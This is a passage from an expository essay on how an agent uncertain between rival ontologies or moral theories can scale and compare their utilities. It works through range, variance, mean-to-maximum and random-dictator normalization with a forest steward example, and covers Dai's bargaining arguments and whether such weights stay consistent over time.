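Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, looks instead for a source of value that the theories share, such as pleasure. This can also lead to a contradiction when there are three theories. Suppose the first values pleasure and knowledge equally, the second values knowledge and beauty equally, and the third values one unit of beauty as much as two of pleasure. If the agent assumes that each good has the same value on both theories that share it, one unit of pleasure equals one of knowledge, which equals one of beauty, which equals two of pleasure. Tarsney's solution requires the agent to have some belief that explains why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this presupposes the comparisons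 it was supposed to justify. An agent with three ontologies faces the same risk of inconsistency if it uses a different reference point for each pair.

### Whether comparisons across theories are facts

All these methods assume that a unit in one ontology can equal a unit in another. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener, 2021) discusses several philosophers who deny this about moral theories. John Broome says that averaging total well-being with well-being per person would be like averaging a distance with a speed. James Hudson imagines someone who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only thing of value. She is certain that one of them is worthless, so she cannot believe in any rate of exchange between them.

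MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are obvious. If two utilitarian theories differ only on whether animals count, the natural assumption is that people matter equally on both. They also think two theories can rank every option identically while one treats the differences between options as larger. In their example, Sophie used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers but now values everyone's equally. She may have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. Both views recommend the same actions, but the second should count for more when she weighs it against a rival theory.

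To explain how this is possible, they compare value with mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about relations, such as one object being twice as heavy as another. Doubling every mass in the universe would then change nothing. Others think that each object has a mass of its own, so the doubled universe would be different. If value works the way mass does on the second view, options have absolute amounts of value, and an agent can compare the amount an option has if one theory is true with the amount it has if another is. This account relies on moral realism, and it does not include a method for finding the ratio. It does not help the steward, whose utilities represent what the landowner wants rather than a quantity that exists independently of anyone's wants.

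A shared reference point can also let one theory dominate. Suppose two theories agree about the value of people alive today, but only one of them also counts people who might be born later. Trillions of lives may be at stake on that theory, so it will determine almost every choice about the distant future even if the agent gives it little credence. MacAskill and colleagues do not think this discredits the comparison. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until calculations ruled this out, the possibility dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad.

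Riedener defines comparisons between theories by how an agent should rank its options given its uncertainty. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, such as being transitive and respecting any ranking on which all the theories agree, it determines a common scale. The steward could find k by asking what credence in ontology A would make cutting and thinning equally good. If the answer is 0.9, k must be 1.8.

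Riedener also argues that at least some comparisons between theories must hold. Suppose you are 99% sure that the welfare of all animals matters and 1% sure that only human welfare does. You can give a million mammals long, happy lives instead of long lives of agony, but one person will get a hangnail. It seems clear that you should, even though this is worse on the human-only theory. If so, a benefit on one theory can outweigh a loss on another, which implies at least a rough rate of exchange between them.

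MacAskill and colleagues argue that a similar proposal by the philosopher Jacob Ross gets the explanation backwards. People judge that the hangnail is worth accepting because they can already see that much more is at stake for the animals. Likewise, a steward who could name 0.9 with confidence would already have a view about k.

Riedener explains the rankings as following from general norms for forming beliefs, which favour simple, coherent sets of beliefs and no more change than the evidence requires. For example, someone who has always valued only pleasure, and then finds evidence that beauty matters too, should normally value pleasure as much as before. This justifies a shared reference point as a default, but an explanation of why the earlier values were mistaken can override it. Someone who believes they idolised kindness because they received little of it as a child has a reason to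 value it less. On this account, the right comparison can differ between people who start with different beliefs.

A reference point can supply a unit only if a theory gives the differences between options definite sizes. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls the lack of a common scale between such theories the "easy problem". The "hard problem" concerns theories that only rank options. Carr doubts that these purely ordinal theories are credible. Such a theory might rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that the bombing is much worse than the smaller gift. Carr thinks many theories fall between these two kinds and represents each by a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

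An agent that combines two such theories has to decide which functions to pair, and nothing in the theories shows which pairing is right. In one of Carr's examples, an agent gives equal credence to two theories, each with two utility functions, and must choose between options P and Q. If the functions are paired one way, P has expected values of 4.5 and 0 and Q has 1 and 2, so each option is better on one pair. If they are paired the other way, P has 2.5 and 2 and Q has 1.5 and 1.5, so P is better on both pairs.

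Allowing every pairing of functions from different theories would lose information. Suppose two theories give self-realisation the same imprecise value, and one of them also values happiness. An outcome that contains both should always be worth more on that theory than on the other, yet some pairings make it worth less. Self-realisation can serve as a reference point even without an exact value, so the agent should pair only functions that give it the same value on both theories.

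## Scaling utilities by their spread over possible policies

A reference point supplies a common unit only if it exists and matters in every candidate ontology. Policies are available under every ontology by definition, so the steward can cut, thin or neglect the aspens whether the wood is forty trees or one organism. Some normalization rules therefore replace the reference point with the spread of the policies' values under each ontology. The scale factor is still w_i = 1 / D_i, but D_i is now this spread. As before, it does not matter whether the steward records the organism's vigour out of ten or as a percentage.

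### From a utility function to a list of values

U_A and U_B share no states, but the values V_i(π) turn each into a list with one number per policy. With the policies in the order cut, thin, neglect, ontology A gives (10, 8, 0) and ontology B gives (0, 10, 0). Both lists cover the same three policies, so the agent can measure their spread in the same way.

Within one ontology, this conversion is linear. Doubling a utility function doubles its list, and the list for the sum of two functions is the sum of their lists. The conversion also removes anything the agent cannot influence. If the landowner likes rain as well as trees, a bonus for rainy years adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it leaves the spread unchanged.

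Some lists of policy values cannot come from any utility function. Suppose the steward sees whether spring is early or late, then either cuts or thins. There are four policies: always cut, always thin, cut only after an early spring, and cut only after a late one. If the steward's policy does not affect the weather, the values of "always cut" and "always thin" have the same sum as the values of the other two, because each pair includes cutting once and thinning once for each kind of spring. So no utility function can give one of the four policies a value of 1 and the rest 0.

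The agent could instead measure the spread of each utility function over the states of the corresponding ontology. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* uses policies because the agent controls them. Ontology B may allow states in which the organism covers a continent, even though none of the steward's policies is likely to produce them. Such states would fully affect a range taken over states, but they affect a policy's value only in proportion to their probability.

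### Four measures of spread

Under ontology i, max V_i, min V_i and mean V_i denote the highest, lowest and average values across policies. The average requires a probability distribution over policies, which for now gives each listed policy equal weight.

- **Range normalization** sets D_i = max V_i − min V_i, so that the best policy is one unit better than the worst under every ontology.
- **Variance normalization** sets D_i to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (V_i(π) − mean V_i)².
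- **Mean-to-maximum normalization** sets D_i = max V_i − mean V_i, the gap between the best policy and one picked at random.
- **Random-dictator normalization** sets D_i = V_i(π_i*) − Σ p_j · V_i(π_j*), where π_j* is the best policy under ontology j and the sum runs over all candidates. The sum is the value, under ontology i, of picking a candidate at random according to the credences and following its best policy.

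For the steward, the average value is 6 under A and 3.33 under B, and the variance is 18.7 under A and 22.2 under B. The random dictator cuts with probability 0.8 and thins with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 under A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 under B. The ratio of the scale factors is k = D_A / D_B. With w_A set to 1 as before, cutting scores 8 and thinning scores 6.4 + 2k.

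| Rule | D_A | D_B | k | Score of thinning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8.4 | Thin |
| Variance | 4.32 | 4.71 | 0.92 | 8.2 | Thin |
| Mean-to-maximum | 4 | 6.67 | 0.6 | 7.6 | Cut |
| Random dictator | 0.4 | 8 | 0.05 | 6.5 | Cut |

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong found the mean-to-maximum rule the most appealing of those he compared. An agent with a single utility function tries to move the outcome from random to best, and the rule makes the difference in utility between the two the same for every function. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he later proposed using a random dictator instead of a random policy, because a random policy is hard to define and may include actions that make no sense under any candidate utility function.

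The random-dictator rule counts credence twice. A's high credence raises its share of the score directly, and it also means the random dictator usually follows A's best policy, which keeps D_A small and w_A large. Armstrong describes this as the rich getting richer. The same thing can happen when nine out of ten equally likely candidates roughly agree. He notes that the obvious corrections make the scale factors discontinuous.

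Double counting does not fully explain why the steward cuts. If the dictator picked A and B with equal probability, k would be 0.2 and the steward would still cut. With only two candidates, this rule always ranks the more probable candidate's best policy above the other's, so the steward would cut even if thinning were worth 9.99 under A.

Double counting can change which action is chosen when a compromise is available. Suppose selective felling is worth 9.8 under A and 9 under B. If A and B are equally likely to be the dictator, selective felling scores 8.2 and beats cutting. If their chances follow the credences instead, it scores 7.93 and loses to cutting, so the steward gives up nine tenths of the organism's value to gain the last fiftieth of the stems' value.

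The rule can still favour compromises that an actual lottery would never select. Suppose there are n equally likely candidates, with n greater than 2. Each gives 1 to its own favourite policy, 1/2 to a second choice that they all share, and 0 to everything else. Their scale factors are equal, so the shared second choice gets a total of n/2 and each favourite gets 1. The agent therefore picks the second choice.

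### Duplicates, irrelevant details and false reports

Suppose the steward lists neglect four times, perhaps once for each of four paths out of the wood. The average value falls to 3 under A and 1.67 under B, so the mean-to-maximum spreads become 7 and 8.33. The ratio k rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and the steward now chooses to thin. The extra entries change the choice even though neglect is the worst policy under A and no better than cutting under B.

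Duplicate policies do not affect range normalization because they cannot change the best or worst value. They do not affect the random-dictator rule either. But under the variance rule, listing thinning twice lowers k from 0.92 to 0.77, which makes the steward switch from thinning to cutting.

Duplicates can also be hard to recognise. If thinning means felling any four of the forty stems, there are 91,390 ways to do it. Suppose these are all equally good, and there is only one way to cut and one way to neglect. If each way counts as a separate policy, k becomes about 9,140 under the mean-to-maximum rule and 0.58 under the variance rule. The mean-to-maximum rule then recommends thinning and the variance rule recommends cutting, the reverse of what they recommended when the list had three entries.

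The agent could give simpler policies more weight, but simplicity depends on the programming language, as it did for the Solomonoff prior. Armstrong raises a related doubt about whether an option that leads to twenty further choices counts as one option or twenty.

Irrelevant observations can also affect the variance rule. Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and the steward learns which it is before acting. Under A the steward's choice matters only in dry years, and under B it matters only in wet years, by the same amount, so k is 1. Now suppose that in wet years the landowner's letter is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. The list must include policies that respond to the colour, even though the colour makes no difference to anyone.

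A policy picked at random makes separate choices for the two colours, so good and bad choices partly cancel. The standard deviation under B therefore falls by a factor of √2, and k rises to 1.41. The range under B stays the same, because the best policy chooses correctly after both colours and the worst chooses wrongly after both. The range rule therefore passes this test, as do the mean-to-maximum and random-dictator rules. Armstrong considers the standard deviation rule's failure a serious worry, because an agent cannot separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones if the colour of ink can change its decisions.

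Another test is whether a utility function and its exact opposite get the same scale factor. They do under the range and variance rules, but not under the mean-to-maximum rule. Under that rule, the spread is 6.67 for B and 3.33 for the opposite goal of harming the organism, which has values (0, −10, 0). A candidate that valued the organism's ill health would therefore get twice the scale factor of one that valued its health.

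All four rules can reward false reports. Suppose a forester supplies the marks for A and wants the steward to cut. Under range normalization, marking thinning as 7 instead of 8 leaves the range at 10 but lowers the score for thinning from 8.4 to 7.6, so the steward cuts. Variance normalization gives some protection against gross exaggeration, because marking thinning as 0 would raise the standard deviation under A from 4.3 to 4.7 and so reduce w_A.

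Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who divide goods by the range rule and may misstate their utilities. Any allocation they could reach by trading from equal incomes, given their true utilities, is also an equilibrium outcome of this game, so misreporting does not rule out such allocations. An agent with several ontologies has no reason to deceive itself, but it may depend on people who do have a reason to deceive it.

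Armstrong concludes that range normalization has the best formal properties of the rules he compares, although he calls it the dumbest of them. Duplicates and irrelevant observations don't affect it, and it treats opposites alike.

### Equal say and the argument for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prefer to scale each theory's utilities to equal variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They start from a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. Someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and give the rest of their credence to the view that lying is wrong unless it saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Equalizing the spread prevents the second view from settling nearly every decision about lying, as it would if saving a life had the same value on both views.

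One of their arguments is geometric. A uniform list, with the same number in every place, cannot influence a choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by the distance from its list to the nearest uniform one. A's list, (10, 8, 0), is √56 ≈ 7.5 away from its nearest uniform list, (6, 6, 6). B's list, (0, 10, 0), is about 8.2 away from its own. For a fixed number of policies, these distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so theories with equal distances have equal variances.

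Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. If distance is the largest difference in any one place, it equals half the range, and the argument supports range normalization. If distance is the sum of the differences, the agent should equalize the average deviation from the median. Both rules give the steward k = 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural, partly because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit it is not obviously correct. Treating all directions alike is also less compelling for complete policies, because utility functions cannot produce lists in every direction, as the example with early and late springs showed.

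Their other argument is based on voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. Suppose we do not know how an agent divides its credence among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this reverses the agent's ranking of two options is proportional to the difference between the options' values on that theory. If the ranking reverses, the gain on that theory equals the same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and adding these squares over all pairs of options gives a number proportional to the variance.

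They prove that, under assumptions that treat the options symmetrically, only variance normalization gives every theory the same expected gain. If we require only that each theory have an equal chance of changing the decision, the agent should equalize the average difference between pairs of options, without squaring the differences. For the steward, the differences are 2, 8 and 10 under A and 0, 10 and 10 under B. Both sets add up to 20, so k is again 1.

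They also give a counterexample to the range rule. Someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save this person's family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as the worst possible outcome is on the utilitarian one. The person must therefore tell the truth, even if their credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

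Variance depends on where most of the policies' values lie. Suppose that under one theory 50 policies are worth 0 and 50 are worth 10, while under another 98 are worth 5, one is worth 0 and one is worth 10. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are 5 and 0.71, so the variance rule gives the second theory about seven times the scale factor of the first. Ordinary differences in value under the second theory then count for more, and the rare extremes no longer determine the scale.

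### Axioms for the range rule

When the range rule is used to combine people's preferences, economists call it "relative utilitarianism". John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones. His theorem does not determine the weights. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proves that scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adding them is the only rule that satisfies a set of further axioms.

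Dhillon and Mertens weakened the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a perfect voting system is impossible. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example of what this excludes. Two people value option f at 1 and 0, option g at 0 and 1, and both value option h at α. It seems reasonable for society to rank h last if α is close to 0 and first if α is close to 1, but Arrow's condition requires the same ranking for every α between 0 and 1. Dhillon and Mertens's main change was to let the strength of preferences matter.

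Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule with simpler axioms. They ask how society trades a higher chance of one person's best alternative, at the expense of that person's worst, against the same kind of change for someone else. Besides respect for unanimity, they impose three conditions:

1. Separability: the rate of exchange between two people depends only on their own preferences. Each person's weight therefore cannot depend on anyone else's.
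2. Invariance: an alternative is redundant if everyone considers it equivalent to some lottery over the others. Changes in people's views about redundant alternatives must not affect the rates. With enough alternatives, this forces each person's weight to be constant.
3. Anonymity: society treats everyone alike, so the weights are equal.

We can apply these axioms to ontologies by treating policies as the alternatives and credences as shares of an electorate, with eight voters out of ten for A and two for B. The probabilities in a lottery over policies can be used under every ontology, since the agent can create the lottery by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin to choose between cutting and neglect is worth 5 under A and 0 under B. If the steward adds this redundant policy, it has no effect under the range rule but lowers k from 0.92 to 0.87 under the variance rule.

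One objection to using the axioms for people does not apply to ontologies. Brandl points out that people may agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose one person is 90% sure of state 1 and wants outcome a, while another is 90% sure of state 2 and wants outcome b. Both favour an act that yields a in state 1 and b in state 2, but they cannot both be right about which state is likely. Brandl therefore uses a weaker unanimity condition. A candidate ontology, however, consists of a model and the utility function to use if that model is correct. If both candidates rank one policy above another, the first policy is better whichever candidate is correct, so the agent can rely on their agreement.

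### Disasters and the set of policies

Adding an option can change which of the existing options these rules recommend. Suppose the steward realises that burning the wood is also an option, worth 0 under A and −10 under B. The range under B grows from 10 to 20, k falls from 1 to 0.5, and the steward switches from thinning to cutting. Any new policy worth between 0 and 10 under A and less than −2.5 under B would cause the same switch.

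In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Paul Christiano objected that the range rule lets remote possibilities determine behaviour. It also gives great weight to a theory on which nothing would be very bad. Armstrong saw no clear reason why the worst policy should matter, and thought counting it might expose an agent to extortion.

One remedy is to ignore options that are worse than another option in some respect and better in none. Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951 that such options can affect the range rule. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) measures each range over the remaining options, known as the Pareto frontier. For the steward, this leaves only cutting and thinning. The range is then 2 under A and 10 under B, so k is 0.2 and the steward cuts. When only two policies remain and the ontologies disagree about them, the range, variance and mean-to-maximum rules all make the gap between the policies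 equally large under both ontologies, so the choice follows the ontology with the higher credence. The steward's marks show that thinning is slightly worse than cutting under A and much better under B, but the sizes of these differences no longer affect the choice.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from the economist Pearce to argue that disasters can be relevant even when no available option leads to them. Four children in a kindergarten prefer x to y, because each would get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we scale utilities over x and y alone, one toy counts as much as a life, and x wins by four to one. If we add possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, we see how little an extra toy matters to them. In the same way, the steward's marks for neglect show that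 the difference between 8 and 10 is small under A.

Peitler and Schlag prove that two versions of the range rule follow from different ways of relaxing Arrow's conditions. One scales utilities over the options currently available, and the other over all possible alternatives in the setting. The discovery of fire leaves the steward's choice unchanged only under the second version, and only if burning was already among the possibilities when the steward set the scale. In that case, k was 0.5 and the steward preferred cutting even before the discovery.

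Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that scaling utilities separately for each decision leads to cycles. In their example, three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| Option | Theory 1 (0.4) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Theory 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options available, each theory in effect gets a vote equal to the agent's credence in it. The agent chooses Q over P by 0.7 to 0.3, R over Q by 0.7 to 0.3, and P over R by 0.6 to 0.4, so its choices form a cycle. The recommended solution is to use the expected spread over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by the probabilities it assigned before it had any evidence. This prevents the cycle because the scale factors stay the same from one decision to the next, but the expected spread is much harder to calculate.

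An agent that scales its utilities once, over complete policies, also avoids such cycles, though whether it should keep those scale factors after learning more is a separate question. But an agent can have an enormous number of complete policies. If it makes ten choices between two actions, and makes one of two observations between each choice and the next, it has 2¹⁰²³. Another commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested that variance may be the most practical measure, because an agent can estimate it from a sample. A sample may easily miss the best and worst policies.

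Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoid listing policies by measuring variance over the actions available at each step. Let Q_i(s, a) be the expected total value, according to theory i, of taking action a in situation s and then following the agent's compromise policy. If there are m actions and μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i(s, a) over them, the spread is the square root of

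σ_i² = E_s[(1/m) · Σ (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²], summing over the actions a.

E_s is an average over the situations that the agent encounters. In each situation, the agent picks the action with the highest sum, over all theories i, of p_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i. A theory can therefore have more influence in situations where, according to the theory, more is at stake than usual. An agent with rival ontologies could apply this method by using its history of observations, which all the ontologies share, as the situation.

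The method is circular, because the scale factors depend on the situations the agent meets, and those depend on the actions the scale factors lead it to choose. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the variances stabilized. The method was more sensitive to irrelevant options than an alternative that gives each theory a limited budget of votes.

### Whether every ontology deserves an equal say

Equal treatment has a moral justification when the utilities belong to people. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the range rule from an axiom of impartiality between two people whose preferences conflict equally strongly. They measure the strength of each person's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that this treats everyone as equally capable of well-being, even if people differ in that capacity. They defend it as an ethical judgement, not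 a factual claim.

Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues report the objection that an ontology has no interests, so giving it too little weight wrongs nobody. They distinguish three uses for their method. It could describe how theories really compare, replace the real comparison to stop improbable theories from dominating, or supply a scale where no real comparison exists. The three researchers disagree about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how they really compare.

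Range normalization can destroy information about how much the steward's choice matters. Consider a variant of A in which the trees are separate but a disease will kill nearly all of them whatever the steward does. Cutting, thinning and neglect are then worth only 0.1, 0.08 and 0, in the same units as A. If the steward gives credence 0.4 to A, 0.4 to the variant and 0.2 to B, thinning beats cutting when k is above 0.404. Range normalization multiplies the variant's values by a hundred relative to A's, so a world where the steward can save almost nothing counts as much as one where the steward can save the whole stand, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

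Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill, suggest combining all theories that share a unit before normalizing the rest. The steward should therefore average A and the variant first, then scale the result against B. This preserves the known difference in stakes within the group but still gives the group as a whole the same spread as B.

Leicht (2023) tries to keep some sensitivity to stakes by giving each theory a fixed total of value to distribute across the options, as in elections where voters can divide several votes among candidates. The range can then differ between theories. The steward's marks add up to 18 under A and 10 under B, which makes k = 1.8 and favours thinning. But the result depends on where each scale puts its zero. Adding 10 to every mark under A would leave the steward's preferences unchanged but raise k to 4.8. Setting the worst option's value to 0, as in a similar proposal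 by the economist Amartya Sen, removes this problem, but the worst option then helps to set the scale again.

A narrow spread can mean either that little is at stake or that the unit is large. If the organism's marks ran only from 5 to 5.1, the steward could not tell which was true without an independent way to compare the organism's health with the number of stems. Range and variance normalization would both scale up those marks until, at equal credence, they had as much influence as the marks for the stems.

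## What happens to the weights when the agent learns more

Normalization by spread uses each policy's expected value, which depends on what the agent knows. A discovery can therefore change the scale factors even if it leaves the agent's credences in the ontologies unchanged.

### A map that changes the scale

Suppose the steward is waiting for an old map that will show whether the aspens continue across the road, beyond the land the steward manages. The wood is equally likely to be small or large, and its size isn't evidence about whether the stems are separate trees. If A is correct, the steward's choice affects only the stems on this side of the road, so the marks are the same whether the wood is small or large. If B is correct, cutting here starves the whole organism, so more is at stake if the wood is large.

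| Policy | Value in A | Value in B if the wood is small | Value in B if the wood is large | Average value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin | 8 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Neglect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the map arrives, the range is 10 under both ontologies, so range normalization sets k to 1. Thinning instead of cutting lowers A's contribution to the score by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. It raises B's contribution by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if the wood is small and by 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 if it is large. The best plan is therefore to cut if the wood is small and thin if it is large. This plan scores 9.1, compared with 8.4 for thinning in both cases.

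The map arrives and shows a small wood. If the steward recomputes the scale factors, the range under B is only 1, so k rises to 10. Thinning then adds 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2 on account of B, which is more than 1.6, so the steward thins, contrary to the plan. If the map had shown a large wood, k would have fallen to 10/19 and thinning would again have added 2, so a steward who recomputes will thin whichever size of wood the map shows.

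Stuart Armstrong accepted that range normalization is inconsistent over time, and proposed doing it once, at a chosen moment. Wei Dai objected that the agent would almost certainly regret this, which suggests a flaw in the method. Armstrong replied that every method based on differences in future expected value has the same feature. In his example, utility u can become 0 or 1 within the next day, after which nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. Utility v becomes 1 only if someone performs the same action every day for ten years. Today both have a range of 1. If the agent normalized two days later, it would multiply u by about ten billion, and the tiny change still possible in u would count as much as the whole ten-year project.

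What an agent learns about its own abilities also changes how it scales each utility function. Dai compared someone who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible with someone whose utility levels off as resources grow. In one scenario, the first person has eight billion times as much at stake when they can control the whole universe as when they control one person's share of it. For the second person, the ratio might be only 2 or 100. An agent that learned it could control the universe would therefore scale down the first utility function far more than the second.

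### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

In 2014 Dai described a deal between two people who disagree about how much scale matters. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare and cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who prefers her benefits soon. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes.

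Tom and Eve agree that if the universe turns out to be the small one, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is the vast one, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom also gains by his own values, because so much welfare is possible in the vast universe that even a slightly better chance of a good future there is worth more to him than anything he could do in the small one.

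Dai then replaced Tom and Eve with parts of a single person who is morally uncertain. In a "moral parliament", each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates who care about scale would have given up their votes in a small universe for more votes in a vast one. Dai wrote that the best current guess in cosmology is that the universe allows only about 10¹²⁰ operations. If the delegates made this deal before they had this estimate, those who care little about scale should now control the parliament.

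Yet Dai still cared about the resources that could go to waste in a universe of this size. He asked whether he should stop caring, as if his delegates had made the deal, and whether they should now make similar deals about open questions in physics.

The steward's original plan has the same structure. It sacrifices the organism if the wood is small and protects it if the wood is large. Averaging with fixed scale factors produces this plan without any bargaining. A reader of Dai's essay made a similar point about a philanthropist who divides money equally between present needs and the long-term future. Even without an imaginary deal, the philanthropist should give more to the long-term future on learning that the universe is vast, because more is at stake there, and less on learning that it is small.

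### Trading influence between people and between worlds

A later argument on the Effective Altruism Forum extends the idea to people with different amounts of power. Suppose you are unsure whether what matters is that each person obeys moral rules or that the total good is as large as possible. Before you know how influential you will be, delegates for the two views could agree that you will follow the rules if you turn out to be an ordinary person and maximize the total good if you turn out to be a leader.

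This argument relies on the assumption that impact follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people have far more than most. The least influential 75% of people then account for 75% of what matters on the first view, since everyone can obey or break the rules, but only about 38% of total impact. If each view had half the influence over everyone, each would control 50% of what matters by its own standard. After the trade, the first controls 75% and the second about 62%. The 38% depends on how unequal impact is. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm of impact, and would fall to about 9% with a standard deviation of 2.

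The same reasoning applies to worlds of different sizes. Delegates for views that add up all the good in a world might give up their influence over every finite world in return for control of the infinite ones. Someone who then finds that they can affect only a finite world should give those views less influence, perhaps none. How much influence the views lose depends on their delegates' bargaining power and on how probable an infinite world seemed beforehand. A view that gives little weight to distant places and times would lose less, because the size of the world matters less on that view.

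### Whether to honour a deal nobody made

One reply to Dai was that delegates should agree on where resources will go after each possible discovery, rather than hand them over unconditionally. But Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional in this way. Its conditions leave Tom with nothing in the small universe, and both parties accept them.

Another doubt is whether an imaginary agreement can bind anyone. Dai's inference relies on a kind of "updateless" reasoning, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its evidence. Dai acknowledged that the conclusion is counterintuitive, that this approach may be wrong, and that nobody knows exactly what it implies for humans. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. *Universes can specialize*, a 2026 essay about cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, is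 more sympathetic and suggests that agents might keep deals that looked good from behind a veil of ignorance even after they learn what it hid. These include deals that give them more power in futures where their preferences have more at stake.

A person could also be unable to keep their side of the bargain. If the universe turned out to be vast, someone who had promised to devote their life to the long-term future might wear themselves out and achieve little. The part of them that cares about scale would then have given something up in return for a benefit it could never receive.

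A compromise is to honour only the deals that the delegates would have made if they had always had the agent's present evidence. If Tom had known that the universe was small, he would not have promised Eve a dollar. This frees the agent from its outdated evidence, but it also cancels every bet on the facts as soon as the result is known, so the delegates cannot use such bets to insure themselves.

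Some trades would survive. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, suggest that an agent facing a series of choices should, at first sight, give priority in each choice to the theory for which that choice has higher stakes than the other choices do. If the agent really will face all the choices, each theory can gain on some of them. But Tom and Eve live in only one of the two universes, so one of them gives something up and gets nothing in return.

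Dai replied to people who would forbid trades altogether that they would probably end up choosing an option that some theories consider worse than an alternative and none consider better. An invented example shows how recomputing the weights can lead to such a choice. The steward gives equal credence to three candidate ontologies and will receive one of three equally likely offers. Each offer is worth −3 under a different candidate and 1 under the other two. Refusing is always worth 0.

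Before the steward knows which offer will come, a plan to accept it has an expected value of (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3 under every candidate, which is worse than refusing. Once the offer arrives, there are only two options, so a steward who rescales in effect gives each candidate one vote, and accepting wins by two to one. The steward therefore accepts every time, even though that plan is worse than refusing under every candidate.

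In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson criticises several approaches that avoid comparisons between theories, including variance normalization. He argues that they sometimes prescribe a sequence of choices with less expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. The objection to Dai's deal is that it binds people to agreements they never made, but refusing all such agreements can lead to choices that are worse according to every one of those theories.

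### Scaling separately for each state of affairs

In the discussion of *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Dai asked Armstrong what happens if an agent normalizes first and learns the size of the universe later. News of a larger universe would lead it to put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism, and news of a smaller one would lead it to put in almost none. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each value x of the uncertain facts X. Instead of dividing a utility function by its average spread,

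D_i = Σ P(X = x) · D_i(x), summing over all x,

the agent divides it by D_i(x), the spread it has if X = x. Here the spread is the difference between the expected utilities of two fixed policies, such as the best one and the baseline.

For the steward, this means k = 10 if the wood is small and k = 10/19 if it is large. The steward can set both values before the map arrives and keep them afterwards, so the plan is to thin in both cases, and the map no longer changes it.

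The drawback is that one unit of the same utility function now counts for different amounts in different circumstances. Armstrong noted that the rescaled utility no longer has the same expected value as before, and that total utilitarianism gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement.

This can distort a decision even when the ontologies don't conflict. Suppose that, before the map arrives, the steward can take one of two precautions. One adds 0.1 to the organism's value if the wood is small, and the other adds 0.5 if it is large. Neither matters under A. Since the two sizes are equally likely, the second precaution is better under B. But with the separate scale factors, the first counts as 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the second as 0.5 × 10/19, or about 0.26, so the steward takes the first.

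The agent can also use a fact as X only if every candidate ontology can describe it, because the method requires each candidate to have a spread for every value of X. For example, X could be the contents of a map, but not the number of separate trees in a single organism.

### Fixing the weights once

If the scale factors stay fixed, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. Consider an observation o whose probability does not depend on the agent's policy. It contributes

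Σ p_i · P_i(o) · w_i · V_i(π | o), summing over all candidate ontologies i,

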